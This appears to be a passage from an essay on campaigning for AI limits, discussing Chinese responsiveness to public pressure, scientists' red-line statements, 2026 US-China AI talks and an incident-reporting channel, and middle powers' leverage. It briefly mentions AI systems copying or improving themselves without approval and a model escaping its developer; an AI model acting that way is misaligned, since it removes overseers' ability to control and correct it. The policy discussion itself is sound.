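The Chinese government pays attention to complaints but tries to stop people from organising around them. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors allowed much online criticism of officials and concentrated on deleting posts that might lead to collective action. Jidong Chen, Pan and Yiqing Xu later sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 county governments. About a third responded, and officials were considerably more likely to respond when the request included a threat of collective action or of a complaint to higher authorities.

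Public anger has also influenced Chinese rules on algorithms. In 2020 a magazine investigation described how delivery companies' software pushed couriers to ride dangerously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces part of China's 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms to the outcry that followed. The regulation required companies to protect workers they schedule by algorithm.

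Those riders had a visible injury and an employer to blame. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people have no such grievance to take to a county office, and a movement that tried to make it a national cause would attract the censors. Public opinion could push the Chinese government to act after an AI accident in China, but until one happens, warnings about loss of control will mostly have to come from experts.

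### Chinese scientists and joint statements

Some of China's most senior scientists already give such warnings. Since 2023, they have met Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the conveners is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. A July 2025 statement from Shanghai called for red lines that governments could verify.

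Yao has at least some access to China's top leaders. Xi Jinping wrote him a letter of praise in June 2024, and the following month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. These events are weak evidence that the scientists changed policy, because Xi may value Yao for training computer scientists, and officials could have learned about AI risk from many other people.

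American sceptics may also suspect that Beijing sends scientists abroad to encourage restraint in others. Velikhov's committee faced the same problem, and the monitoring stations addressed it better than another statement would have, because foreigners could check the recordings. Chinese and American researchers could test ways of tracking AI chips or confirming the size of a training run. Software is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, though, and companies on both sides would worry about losing their secrets.

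### A dialogue that started in trade talks

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration's trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks focus on systems beyond human control.

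On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

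The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next dialogue was set for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, but even that would be far short of a pause.

Public pressure may have helped bring about the September agreement, which came 17 days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But similar diplomacy had taken place without a public outcry. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The summer's incidents also gave both governments a reason to want an alert system, regardless of public opinion.

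The influence of expert contact is just as hard to trace. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Scientists at the International Dialogues would agree, but China's government had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before most of their meetings. Officials may have listened to scientists even earlier, but Xi's statement isn't evidence that the recent meetings changed his mind.

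The agreements so far needed no vote in Congress, so Trump could make them without a movement behind him. A binding pause would need much more domestic support, and Trump is still an obstacle. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department introduced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Republicans' losses in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

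Campaigners could still make the incident channel more useful by winning laws at home. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public doesn't know who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The US government also can't warn China about an escaped model if the developer hasn't reported the escape. A national reporting law like the one in the FRONTIER Act would help, and campaigners can press Congress for it without China's consent.

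### Countries without a leading AI company

Movements may find it easier to win laws in countries with less of an AI industry to lose, but those laws will restrain fewer of the leading AI companies. New Zealand's anti-nuclear movement had a similar problem. The country's government barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports and made the ban law in 1987. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand over the ban but did not give up its nuclear weapons.

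Many small countries acting together may still lack the necessary power. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. The 1997 treaty against landmines did more good, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, because each country that gave up mines made some fields safer. Under a ban on superintelligence, by contrast, members would still be in danger if one country outside the treaty built an uncontrollable system.

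Middle powers have more influence when companies need something from them. The EU can require tests from any developer that wants to sell a powerful model to Europeans, but not from a California company that only uses its model internally. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has for years refused to let it sell them to China. A Dutch movement could demand that the government also use this power to get limits on AI, but it would have to persuade politicians to defy the country's most valuable company and probably the United States.

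Middle powers can also bring the larger ones together, as Britain did with the United States and China at Bletchley Park in 2023. British campaigners can press for Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill and hold Andy Burnham to his promise about the G20 presidency. They have much less influence over whether the United States and China agree to anything once they meet.
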